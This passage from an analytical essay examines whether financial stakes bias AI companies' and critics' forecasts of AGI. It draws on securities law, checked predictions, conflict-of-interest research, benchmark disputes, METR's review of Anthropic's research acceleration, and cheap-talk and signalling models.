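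The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives listed companies further protection. Its "safe harbour" blocks private lawsuits over a forward-looking statement if the company labels it as one and gives meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the investors can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. Congress excluded statements made in connection with an IPO, when investors have the least experience of a company. The safe harbour covers only companies that already report regularly to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and it doesn't stop the SEC from suing.

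A forecast of AGI in Anthropic's prospectus had less legal protection than the same forecast would have on a call with shareholders in 2027. OpenAI isn't listed yet, so no safe harbour covers what Altman tells investors now, though he can still argue that a remark was puffery or an honest opinion.

Even in an IPO, specific warnings can keep a forecast from being legally misleading, under a doctrine that courts call "bespeaks caution". In 1993 a federal appeals court used it to reject a suit by people who had bought bonds in Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino. The prospectus stated a belief that the casino would earn enough to pay its debts, but it also explained in detail why the casino might not.

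In the most quoted part of its prospectus, Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The warning appears in the section on risks, which takes up 93 of the 335 pages. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS that sprawling lists of risks are common. Lawyers have every reason to include any danger that might later reduce the share price. So the warning is weak evidence that Anthropic was advertising its power, and fairly weak evidence that it was afraid.

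The SEC has punished false claims about AI, but the best-known cases concerned what a product already did, which can be checked without waiting. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had claimed to use AI in ways they did not. In April 2025 the SEC accused Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, of raising over $42 million by saying that AI completed customers' purchases when contractors did so by hand. The SEC does not appear to have sued anyone over a forecast of AGI, and it would struggle to win such a case unless the speaker had privately written that the forecast was false.

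### Whether warnings of danger are marketing

Some critics believe that nearly all talk of AGI, including warnings about its dangers, serves to sell AI. The AI Now Institute, a research group that opposes the concentration of power in technology companies, argued this in *Artificial Power* (2025). It called AGI "the argument to end all arguments", because companies can excuse almost any present harm, including financial losses, pollution and damage to workers, by promising that AGI will cure diseases and fix the climate. In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna argue that people who promise paradise and people who fear extinction share a false belief in the machines' power. On their view, someone who warns that a chatbot's successor may take over the world is still telling the public that the chatbot is the start of something immensely powerful.

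OpenAI gave these critics a good example in February 2019, when it announced a language model called GPT-2 but at first released only a small version, citing the danger of misuse. The caution may have been sincere, but newspaper reports of an AI too dangerous to release also brought the company far more attention than an ordinary technical paper would have. OpenAI released the full model nine months later and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

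Marcus accepts only part of the argument. He regularly accuses AI companies of exaggerating to raise money, and thezvi quotes him as saying there is no "chance in hell" that Anthropic will meet its financial projections. But he also treats AI as dangerous. He signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems, and has asked the US Senate for stricter regulation.

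Most of the companies with the most AI to sell don't warn of catastrophe, which suggests that such warnings are not good marketing. Nvidia earns more from AI than any developer of models does, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI. In January 2026 he complained that "doomer" stories were hurting the industry. The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm owns stakes in many AI companies, compared fear of AI to a cult in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. Both men have as much reason as anyone to find out how fear affects sales, and they evidently think it is bad for business.

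Andreessen also offered a more cynical explanation for why some AI companies warn of danger. He thinks they want rules that only large companies can afford to follow. This is plausible, and an industry-wide slowdown like the one Amodei proposed in September 2026 might also suit a company that is already ahead. But if he is right, the warnings are aimed at lawmakers rather than customers, and they succeed only if lawmakers adopt that kind of regulation and not others.

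The warnings now also create legal and financial risks for the companies. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm. A company that has spent years describing such harm will find it hard to plead that it didn't know. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe involving AI, a disclosure that seems unlikely to attract buyers.

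Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon is less useful as evidence, because the company was punished for refusing certain uses of Claude, not for predicting AGI or warning that it may be dangerous. In February 2026 Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude after Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but that an appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's label of "supply-chain risk" in September.

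How companies talk to different audiences is more revealing. thezvi, who takes the danger of extinction very seriously, read Anthropic's prospectus closely and concluded that the company had played the danger down and tried to sound normal. If warnings of extinction attracted investors, one would expect the opposite. But the warnings did not drive investors away, since Anthropic sold more shares than it had first planned, at a price above the top of its range.

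Some warnings help sales much more than others. A warning that a system could do the work of half the office, or find every weakness in a bank's software, may also make employers and banks want to buy it. But a warning that nobody knows how to control such systems gives the bank a reason to wait and the government a reason to intervene. Marketing is therefore a good explanation for warnings about what these systems can do, but a poor one for warnings that they can't be controlled.

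Statements that serve a company's interests but may also be sincere are the hardest to judge. In September 2026 Altman said that OpenAI would not list its shares that year because of concerns about AI safety, and called even a 10% risk of human extinction by the end of the decade "unacceptable". OpenAI also had good financial reasons to wait, because it was losing over $13 billion a quarter and AI shares were falling. But Altman had already called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival in February 2015, ten months before he helped to found OpenAI. He therefore probably did not invent the fear for marketing purposes, though he may still choose when to mention it.

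### Sceptics, safety groups and the press

Some prominent sceptics also have something to sell. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that language models will never reach human-level intelligence. He left Meta to start AMI Labs, which is developing another kind of AI and raised about $1 billion in March 2026. Investors have little reason to fund an alternative unless they believe that language models will fall short. Marcus has founded two AI companies, sold one to Uber, and written several books and a popular newsletter. The investor Michael Burry disclosed bets against Nvidia and the software company Palantir in November 2025, and started a paid newsletter the same month.

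LeCun made his argument for years while he worked for Meta, which was spending heavily on language models, so his new company can't be the source of his belief. But the company does give him a new reason not to change his mind.

Organisations that work on AI safety gain when people believe AGI is near. A donor who expects AGI in 2028 will give more, and sooner, than one who expects it in 2090. Some of the people involved also have ties to the companies. Holden Karnofsky, the co-founder of Open Philanthropy who defended Cotra's forecast, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and has worked at Anthropic since 2025. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, was an early investor in Anthropic. Many Anthropic employees have pledged shares to charity, and if some of that money goes to safety groups, those groups will receive more if Anthropic's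 share price is high.

Yet these interests have not always led to forecasts that AGI is near. Davidson's and Cotra's reports for Open Philanthropy were both less alarming than a fundraiser would have wanted. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but they give it free access to their models, and it could hardly do its work without that access.

News organisations gain readers from stories that AGI is near and from stories that it is failing to arrive. "AGI by 2028" and "The AI bubble is bursting" are better headlines than "Experts remain uncertain". CBS mentioned the 93 pages of risks in its headline and asked what could possibly go wrong, while Ritter's remark that such lists are common appeared in the article. Publishers also have money at stake in particular companies. News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, signed a deal with OpenAI in 2024 that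 was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. *The New York Times* has been suing OpenAI since December 2023 for training on its articles.

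## Whether people with a stake forecast differently

AI companies have reasons to say that AGI is near, but that doesn't prove they are exaggerating. Some of their leaders' predictions have reached their deadlines, so anyone can compare them with what happened. Researchers have also compared forecasts from groups with different interests, and in medicine and finance they have measured how far money changes what experts conclude.

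### Predictions that have come due

| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, March 2021 | Programs will "read legal documents and give medical advice" within five years | March 2026 | Right |
| Mustafa Suleyman, June 2023 | Language models' false statements will be "largely eliminated" by 2025 | End of 2025 | Wrong |
| Dario Amodei, August 2023 | In two or three years, a model could seem like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation | August 2026 | Roughly right |
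| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI will be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year" | End of 2025 | Wrong |
| Altman, January 2025 | AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 and materially change companies' output | End of 2025 | Half right |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Wrong |
| Altman, June 2025 | Systems that "can figure out novel insights" will probably arrive in 2026 | End of 2026 | Apparently right, in mathematics |
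| OpenAI, October 2025 | OpenAI will have an automated "research intern" by September 2026 | September 2026 | Right, by OpenAI's own measure |
| Demis Hassabis, 2026 | AGI will arrive in 2029 or 2030 | End of 2030 | Open |
| Musk, August 2026 | AI will be able to do anything digital by the end of 2027 | End of 2027 | Open |

Of the eight predictions that have come due, four were more or less right, three were wrong and one was half right. That tally proves very little, because choosing different predictions would change it. Marcus recalls in *Promises are cheap* that in 2019 Musk promised a million robotaxis for 2020, and in a list of promises like that, almost all would have failed. Journalists tend to repeat bold predictions and forget dull ones, while executives remind people of their successes. For a fair test, someone would have to record every dated prediction by a fixed group of executives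 as they made it, and do the same for similar people with nothing at stake. Nobody seems to have done this.

Several of the verdicts depend on wording. Altman wrote only that agents "may" have these effects in 2025, so no outcome could contradict him. Companies sold agents that year, and programmers adopted them quickly. But Marcus cites the Remote Labor Index, a test built from paid online jobs, on which AI could do only 2.5% of the work in December.

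OpenAI defined its research intern as a system that can, under human direction, do well-specified tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In September 2026 it announced that it had one. In October its agents still failed about two-thirds of the research tasks that take a person four to eight hours, so whether the claim is true depends on how many failures and how much human help the definition allows.

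Suleyman, who later became head of Microsoft's AI division, made a prediction that was easier to judge when he said that AI making things up would be largely eliminated. Marcus points to a database of court cases in which lawyers had relied on things that AI made up. It held 112 cases in early 2025 and 914 less than a year later. The increase probably reflects more lawyers using AI, so it doesn't show that the models got worse, but it does show that the problem had not been largely eliminated.

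In March 2025, Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and that in twelve months it "may" be writing essentially all of it. Shibu (2025), in *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*, repeated the second part that December with "will" in place of "may". Shibu also describes a study from that August in which Anthropic's engineers could fully delegate at most 20% of their work to Claude. This doesn't refute Amodei's prediction, because an engineer can direct and check every step while Claude writes nearly all the code.

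In October 2025 Amodei said that the 90% prediction had come true inside Anthropic and at some of its customers. But Anthropic later reported that AI wrote over 80% of the code merged into its products in May 2026. Unless Amodei was counting something else, the share had probably not reached 90% when he spoke. Tom's Hardware noted that nobody had audited the 80% figure and that Anthropic had filed to go public a few days before publishing it.

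So even at Anthropic, where the prediction had the best chance of coming true, it was at least eight months late. But shortly before Amodei made it in March 2025, Claude was writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's code. Someone who expected little to change was further from the truth than he was.

Musk has repeatedly set new deadlines, each later than the last. In July 2020 he expected AI to be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. In April 2024 he set a deadline about twenty months away, and in August 2026 he set another sixteen months away. He was right to expect fast progress, but his dates are almost no help in predicting when AI will reach any particular point.

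People without such stakes have also made large errors, often by underestimating progress. For example, the superforecasters, who had no AI products to sell, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a mathematics gold medal by 2025.

### Motive, selection and inside knowledge

Even a complete record of executives' forecasting errors wouldn't show what caused them. People at AI companies might give early dates because they gain financially from doing so, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to take such jobs, or because they know things that outsiders don't. If money is the cause, a person's forecast should change when their financial stake changes. If people who expect AGI soon choose these jobs, they should have given early dates before they were hired. If insiders know more, they should forecast more accurately than outsiders on questions whose answers can be checked.

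AI Impacts reported in 2015 that researchers working on AGI expected it much sooner than other AI researchers did. The gap was about five years between the most optimistic people in each group, but at least sixty years between the least optimistic. This analysis drew on public statements like those Armstrong and Sotala studied, and people who volunteer a prediction in public tend to give early dates. The gap is smaller when everyone answers the same question. In a survey published by Müller and Bostrom, 72 people who had attended AGI conferences in 2012 gave a median of 2040 for a 50% chance of human-level AI, while the 29 respondents from a list of the hundred most cited AI researchers gave 2050.

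Hardly anyone at those conferences stood to make a fortune from AGI. DeepMind was two years old, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist. People who worked on AGI therefore often predicted early dates before there was much money in doing so, which suggests that optimists choose the field. But their careers and reputations depended on AGI being possible, so they still had some stake in the answer.

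The histories of some well-known forecasters fit the same explanation. Hassabis has said he thought of AGI as a twenty-year project when he co-founded DeepMind in 2010, which already implied a date of about 2030. His co-founder Shane Legg wrote in 2011 that his average date for AGI was 2028. In 2023, nine years after Google bought the company, Legg still gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2028. Kokotajlo published his first scenario before he joined OpenAI. When he left in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth as a result. His forecasts have remained among the earliest.

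People with large stakes also disagree with one another. Few companies depend as much on investors' faith in superintelligence as Safe Superintelligence, yet its co-founder Ilya Sutskever said in November 2025 that AI able to learn as well as people, and then surpass them, was five to twenty years away. LeCun was sceptical that AGI was near throughout his years at Meta.

These cases show that a stake doesn't determine what a person predicts, but they can't rule out that stakes influence forecasts more generally. A company can choose which of its employees speak in public. Someone who has spent a career on AGI may also sincerely find the evidence for it more convincing than an outsider would, in which case their private emails would match their public statements.

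Comparing the answers of people with different employers would be a better test, but the large surveys reach few researchers at the leading companies. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched its panel in 2025, it reported that its median expert expected much less progress than the leaders of those companies did. It was comparing survey answers from hundreds of people with public remarks by a few chief executives, so the difference could come from speaking in public as well as from having a stake. Progress has since outpaced the panel's short-range forecasts, so the leaders may have been right to expect more.

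Insiders do sometimes know more. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it had not released by early November. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who looked only at released models could plausibly say that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old pace, but that the unreleased ones make this hard to maintain. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

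thezvi adds that Ryan Greenblatt of the independent AI safety group Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. In September Anthropic published an estimate of at least 1.5, and six weeks later METR's staff, who had seen the company's internal data, reported that progress there was about twice as fast as before. These numbers don't all measure exactly the same thing, but the company seems to have been closer than an outsider with no financial stake.

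People's reports about their own work are harder to interpret. In May, METR (2026) published a survey in which the median respondent said AI tools made them three times as fast. The same people said the *value* of their work had increased less, by a factor of 1.4 to 2 depending on the question. In October, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model said it made them about twelve times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. They own shares in the company, which might lead them to overstate the gain, but they also had a better model than almost anyone else. Comparing their answers with those in METR's survey can't separate these two effects. Anthropic's figure also came from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji.

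People who aren't selling AI can also overrate how much it helps them. In a randomised trial, METR (2025) had experienced programmers work on their own open-source projects, sometimes with AI tools and sometimes without. They took 19% longer with the tools but believed the tools had made them faster. The trial used the tools of early 2025, so it is weak evidence of how much today's models help.

### What money does in other fields

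Medicine has the best evidence on how a financial interest affects findings, because thousands of studies of drugs and devices report who paid for them. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared sponsored studies with others. It was a review for Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence. Studies sponsored by manufacturers reported favourable results 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the independent studies of a treatment gave favourable results, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

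The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks of their methods, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. But a company can get a favourable result without breaking any rule, for instance by comparing its new drug with too low a dose of an old one, or by not publishing a trial that failed. It may also pay mainly for trials of drugs it has good reason to think will work, which would produce more favourable results without any bias.

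Lundh and colleagues also found that the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with the studies' own results only 0.83 times as often as those of other studies. The innocent explanation, that sponsors choose good drugs to test, doesn't account for this, because choosing good drugs would not make researchers describe their results less accurately.

The evidence from nutrition research is weaker than its reputation. In 2007 Lenard Lesser and colleagues examined studies of soft drinks, juice and milk. None of the experiments paid for entirely by industry reached an unfavourable conclusion, compared with 37% of those without industry money. In 2016 Nicholas Chartres, Alice Fabbri and Lisa Bero combined eight such comparisons, covering 340 studies on many foods. Favourable conclusions were 1.31 times as common among the sponsored studies, which is close to the figure for medicine, but the confidence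 interval ran from 0.99 to 1.72, so there might be no difference.

Stock analysts are a closer comparison, because their job is to forecast. In the 1990s many of them worked for banks that also earned fees by selling the shares of companies the analysts wrote about. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Roni Michaely and Kent Womack, 1999) examines "buy" recommendations for companies that had gone public in 1990 and 1991. In the year after the recommendation, shares recommended by a bank that had sold them did 5.3% worse than shares in companies of similar size, while those recommended by analysts at other banks did 13.1% better.

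Selection could explain some of this gap too, since a company going public will prefer a bank that thinks highly of it. Poor analysts at a few banks probably don't explain it, because Michaely and Womack found that most banks' recommendations of their own clients did worse than their recommendations of other companies.

A study by Hsiou-wei Lin and Maureen McNichols (1998) bears more directly on AGI. Analysts whose banks had managed a company's share offering gave it more favourable recommendations and higher long-run growth forecasts than other analysts did, but their earnings forecasts for the next year or two were generally no higher. People soon find out whether an earnings forecast was right, but by the time a five-year growth forecast proves wrong, the bank has collected its fee and few people remember who made the forecast.

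In *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (2014), Ulrike Malmendier and Devin Shanthikumar used a similar contrast to distinguish sincere optimism from salesmanship. An analyst who honestly overrates a company should give it both a very positive recommendation and a high earnings forecast. Small investors mostly follow recommendations, while professionals pay attention to earnings forecasts. Many analysts with a conflict of interest combined an overly positive recommendation with a modest earnings forecast, which is hard to explain as an honest mistake. In 2002 New York's attorney general found more direct evidence at the bank Merrill Lynch. Its best-known internet analyst, Henry Blodget, had called a company "a piece of junk" in a private email while publicly recommending its shares.

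These percentages don't apply directly to forecasts of AGI. The bias could well be larger there, because a drug company has to run a trial and count patients, while an executive can name a year without collecting any data. But the bias probably appears in the same places, so conclusions drawn from a measurement deserve more suspicion than the measurement itself, and a company's ten-year forecast deserves more than its forecast for next year's models.

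Amodei's prediction about code shows the limits of the second rule, since he gave himself six months at most and still missed. Analysts who keep getting earnings wrong can lose their standing with professional investors, but executives don't seem to face a similar penalty.

### Company claims that outsiders checked

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that a new model, o3, had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI had put together. No earlier model had solved more than about 2%. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the problems. OpenAI also had most of the problems and solutions, although Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on them. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding, and in January Epoch apologised for not being more open.

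When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and got about 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI had announced in December. OpenAI could have got the higher score without cheating, because it had tested a different version of the model from the one it released and allowed more computing for each problem. Its December chart also showed a lower score, close to Epoch's, for a more ordinary attempt. But people remembered the 25%, and OpenAI had also paid for the test.

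OpenAI had a similar choice of numbers in September 2026, this time in public. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gave GPT-6 Astra two scores on the same day. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that presents the games to a model and manages its memory. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used memory features designed by OpenAI.

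OpenAI said that its model had saturated the test. The model scored higher with OpenAI's features than without them. The higher score matters to people who will use the model with those features. The lower score is better for comparing companies or extending a trend, because other models took the test without OpenAI's features. The lower score was still remarkable, since no leading model had reached 1% in March.

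METR's assessment of Anthropic was a far larger check, and it concerned the claim that AI is speeding up AI development, which matters more to AGI forecasts. Anthropic's public evidence for this came mostly from its own staff and records. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day as before, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the real productivity gain. Earlier, its staff had said that a Mythos model made them four times as productive, and the company had said this matched its own experience. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* took the claim to mean that AI was as useful as having every employee work four hours for each hour on the clock, and called this very unlikely.

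From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR's researchers its internal benchmark scores, training metrics and staff surveys, and let them interview about fifteen employees. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR worked only from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) largely supports what the company had been saying. It concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, and that AI probably accounts for most of the speedup. The researchers would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

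Their main measurement was Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval doesn't cover every source of doubt. Brinsa notes that other assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most fitted the data about equally well.

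Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a post on an anonymous blog, reports that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR reportedly saw two possible reasons. Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals, or the index may have understated how good its earlier models were, in which case some of the apparent acceleration was not real.

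METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply begun to increase its training compute faster. Its guess that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration is much less certain. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without AI would be 1.2. AI would then multiply the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7, the figure Lifland and colleagues used to move their forecast to 2027. The staff's twelvefold gain in productivity is far larger, but both figures can be roughly true, because an experiment that takes an hour to set up instead of a day still has to wait for computers to run it, and may not produce a useful result.

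Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove anything confidential, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that its researchers found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. He said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Those reasons are plausible, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement.

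METR has at least been willing to disagree with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, and criticised the report's staff survey for its small sample and wording. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations they make predictions about, but also say that the companies are best placed to track how far AI is automating their research. An outside group that works with a company's data and under its redactions is a compromise between independence and access.

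METR found that Anthropic had understated, rather than exaggerated, how much AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). METR also read a private version. Brinsa reports that this version gave a central estimate of just under a 2x speedup, and that Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low but still considered a figure above 2x plausible. One of its main indicators implied 1.97x. METR said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

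Anthropic had a reason to prefer a low number in that report. Its safety policy sets thresholds for how much AI accelerates research, and a company that admits to crossing one invites demands for stronger precautions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic may simply have been cautious, since 1.97 is less than two and its staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. Either way, a reader who routinely discounted Anthropic's claims about its progress would have ended up further from METR's finding.

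## How much weight an interested forecast deserves

When a company says AGI is near, some people believe it because its staff use systems that nobody outside has seen. Others conclude that AGI must be far away, because the company would profit if the public thought it was near.

The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Shrinking AGI timelines*, accepts that company leaders want to hype their work and raise money, but points out that they also have the best view of the next generation of systems. It says they have been among the most right about recent progress, though too optimistic, and guesses that they will be wrong by "maybe only" a few years. But as in Fermi's case, what insiders see helps mainly with forecasts for the next year or so.

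People who treat a company's motive as proof that its claim is false commit the *genetic fallacy*, which is judging a claim by its source instead of its evidence. They often compare AI executives with the tobacco executives who denied that smoking caused cancer. Those denials were false, but nobody showed that by studying the executives' motives. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill questioned patients in London hospitals and found that heavy smoking was more common among those with lung cancer. The tobacco companies' motive was a good reason to ignore their assurances and look for evidence like this.

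### What a biased statement is worth

A statement is evidence for a claim if the speaker is more likely to make the statement when the claim is true than when the claim is false. The *likelihood ratio* is the first probability divided by the second.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is near. An executive who is raising money has a 95% chance of saying it is near if that is true, and a 90% chance of saying so if it is false. In 1,000 possible worlds that fit everything the listener knows, AGI is near in 200, and the executive says so in 190 of those. AGI is not near in the other 800, but the executive still says it is in 720 of them. The listener therefore hears the statement in 910 worlds, and it is true in 190 of them, so hearing it raises the listener's probability from 20% to about 21%.

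An independent researcher might have a 70% chance of saying that AGI is near if it is, and a 20% chance of saying so if it isn't. If a listener starts with a 20% probability that AGI is near, then out of 1,000 possible worlds, they would hear the statement in 140 of the 200 where it is true and 160 of the 800 where it is false. Hearing it would therefore raise their probability from 20% to 47%.

| What the listener hears | Probability if AGI is near | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Listener's new probability |
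|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive says AGI is near | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 21% |
| Independent researcher says AGI is near | 0.70 | 0.20 | 3.5 | 47% |
| Executive declines to say AGI is near | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 11% |

An executive's refusal to say that AGI is near changes a listener's view much more than the usual claim that it is, because the refusal is unexpected. Ilya Sutskever's estimate of five to twenty years was informative in this way, because his company had little to gain from such a wide range.

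A biased statement is therefore weak evidence for a claim, but it is rarely evidence against it. It would count against the claim only if the executive were *more* likely to say that AGI is near when it isn't. This could happen if a company whose research has stalled needs investors badly, while a company close to success prefers to keep quiet. But even if the probability of the executive saying it were 0.80 when AGI is near and 0.95 when it isn't, the listener's estimate would fall only from 20% to 17%.

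Nobody can measure these probabilities exactly, but a speaker's record helps in estimating one of them. Elon Musk's missed deadlines, for example, should raise listeners' estimate of how likely he is to make such claims when they are false.

Hearing the same statement from more executives doesn't help much either. If ten of them independently made the statement in the example, the listener's probability would rise to 30%. But executives compete for the same investors and react to one another's announcements, so after nine such statements, a tenth adds almost no evidence.

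A change in a speaker's forecast can be more informative than the forecast itself. Demis Hassabis worked for the same employer when he said AGI was five to ten years away and when he said it was two to three years away. A constant incentive can't explain the difference, although pressure from rivals might have grown between the two forecasts.

### Cheap talk

Economists use the term *cheap talk* for statements that carry no direct penalty for the speaker, whether or not they are true. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) uses an example to explain when such statements can still be informative. A company, Rayco, can offer Sally a demanding job or an undemanding one, and only she knows how able she is. If she would be happiest in the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie, and Rayco can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it regardless of her ability,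 she will always claim to be able, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim.

Most AI executives are probably somewhere between these two cases. They may want investors to expect AGI sooner than it will arrive, but not so soon that the company visibly fails to deliver a year later. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a better-informed speaker whose interests partly match the listener's. The speaker can communicate only in broad categories, which become broader as their interests diverge.

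They can become very broad. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 4 Cheap Talk* sets out a standard version of the model, in which each side's loss is the square of the distance between what the listener believes and what that side wants the listener to believe. Suppose that AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 20 years, and that an executive knows the exact date but wants investors to expect it three years too early. Investors can't correct for this by adding three years to the date they hear, because the executive would anticipate the correction and name a date three years earlier still.

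The executive can still credibly choose between "soon" and "not soon". If the dividing line is *x* years away, investors who hear "soon" will expect AGI in *x*/2 years on average, and those who hear "not soon" will expect it in (*x* + 20)/2 years. When AGI is exactly *x* years away, the executive wants them to believe *x* − 3. Neither message tempts the executive to cheat if that number lies halfway between the two beliefs:

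*x* − 3 = ½ [*x*/2 + (*x* + 20)/2]

The solution is *x* = 16, so the executive says "soon" whenever AGI is up to 16 years away, which covers four-fifths of the possible dates. Three categories would be possible if the executive wanted investors to expect AGI only one year too early, but investors could learn nothing if the executive wanted them to expect it five or more years too early.

Real executives don't know the date, and investors don't know exactly how biased the executives are. Farrell and Rabin also observe that people seem to lie less than game theory predicts. The model still explains how an executive's "soon" can be technically informative but almost useless for planning.

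### Spending on data centres

Some acts are more convincing than talk because they would be a large sacrifice for someone who didn't believe the claim. The economist Michael Spence made this idea famous in the 1970s with the example of education. If studying is harder for less able people, an employer can learn something about a graduate's ability from the degree, even if the course taught nothing useful. An act works as a signal of belief only if it is a greater burden for people who don't believe the claim than for people who do. Even a perfect signal shows only what someone believes, and a sincere person can be wrong about AGI.

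Capital spending is by far the largest candidate for such a signal. The biggest single project of the 1980s AI boom, a knowledge base called Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade, according to Sarma and colleagues. They estimate that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta spend more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure, and Tom's Hardware has since put the four companies' total planned capital spending for 2026 at about $725 billion. The innocent explanation is that people who understand the technology expect it to transform the economy and are betting a great deal of money on it.

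But the companies that spend the most are often the ones that make the boldest forecasts, as Sarma and colleagues point out, so their spending doesn't independently confirm what they say. They may also spend out of fear that a rival will get there first, or because they have few other attractive uses for so much cash. Microsoft is one of the four, although its chief executive, Satya Nadella, has dismissed companies' claims to have reached AGI. In a podcast interview quoted in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI*, he predicted an "overbuild" of computing and said "everybody's going to race".

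Large investments can make sense even for a company that thinks AGI is unlikely. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on data centres that will earn $80 billion from ordinary AI services, or $1 trillion if AGI arrives while they are still in use. If the chance of AGI is *p*, the company breaks even when 1,000*p* + 80(1 − *p*) = 100, which makes *p* about 2%. The spending shows that these companies expect high demand for computing, but they may still think AGI has only a small chance of arriving.

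### Resignations

Employees who give up shares to speak freely do so at their own expense. Daniel Kokotajlo expected to lose most of his family's wealth when he refused to sign OpenAI's agreement in 2024. OpenAI dropped its threat to take his shares after journalists reported it, but he couldn't have counted on that when he refused. In September 2026 NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned before his shares vested and had warned that AI could kill all humans.

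Seeking attention seems a poor explanation for giving up a fortune, even though someone who publishes forecasts for a living benefits from the attention a dramatic resignation brings. A stronger objection is that the sacrifice may have felt smaller than it looks to outsiders, because people who expect AI to kill everyone or make money obsolete have less use for shares. But that objection also assumes that they mean what they say.

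Resignations are therefore good evidence of sincerity but much weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive. The leading companies employ thousands of people, a few of whom would probably hold extreme views whatever the truth was. Many colleagues of those who resigned saw the same systems and stayed, though they also had a financial reason to. Those who leave mostly warn that AI is dangerous, and someone can believe that without expecting AGI in any particular year.

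### Pauses and calls to slow down

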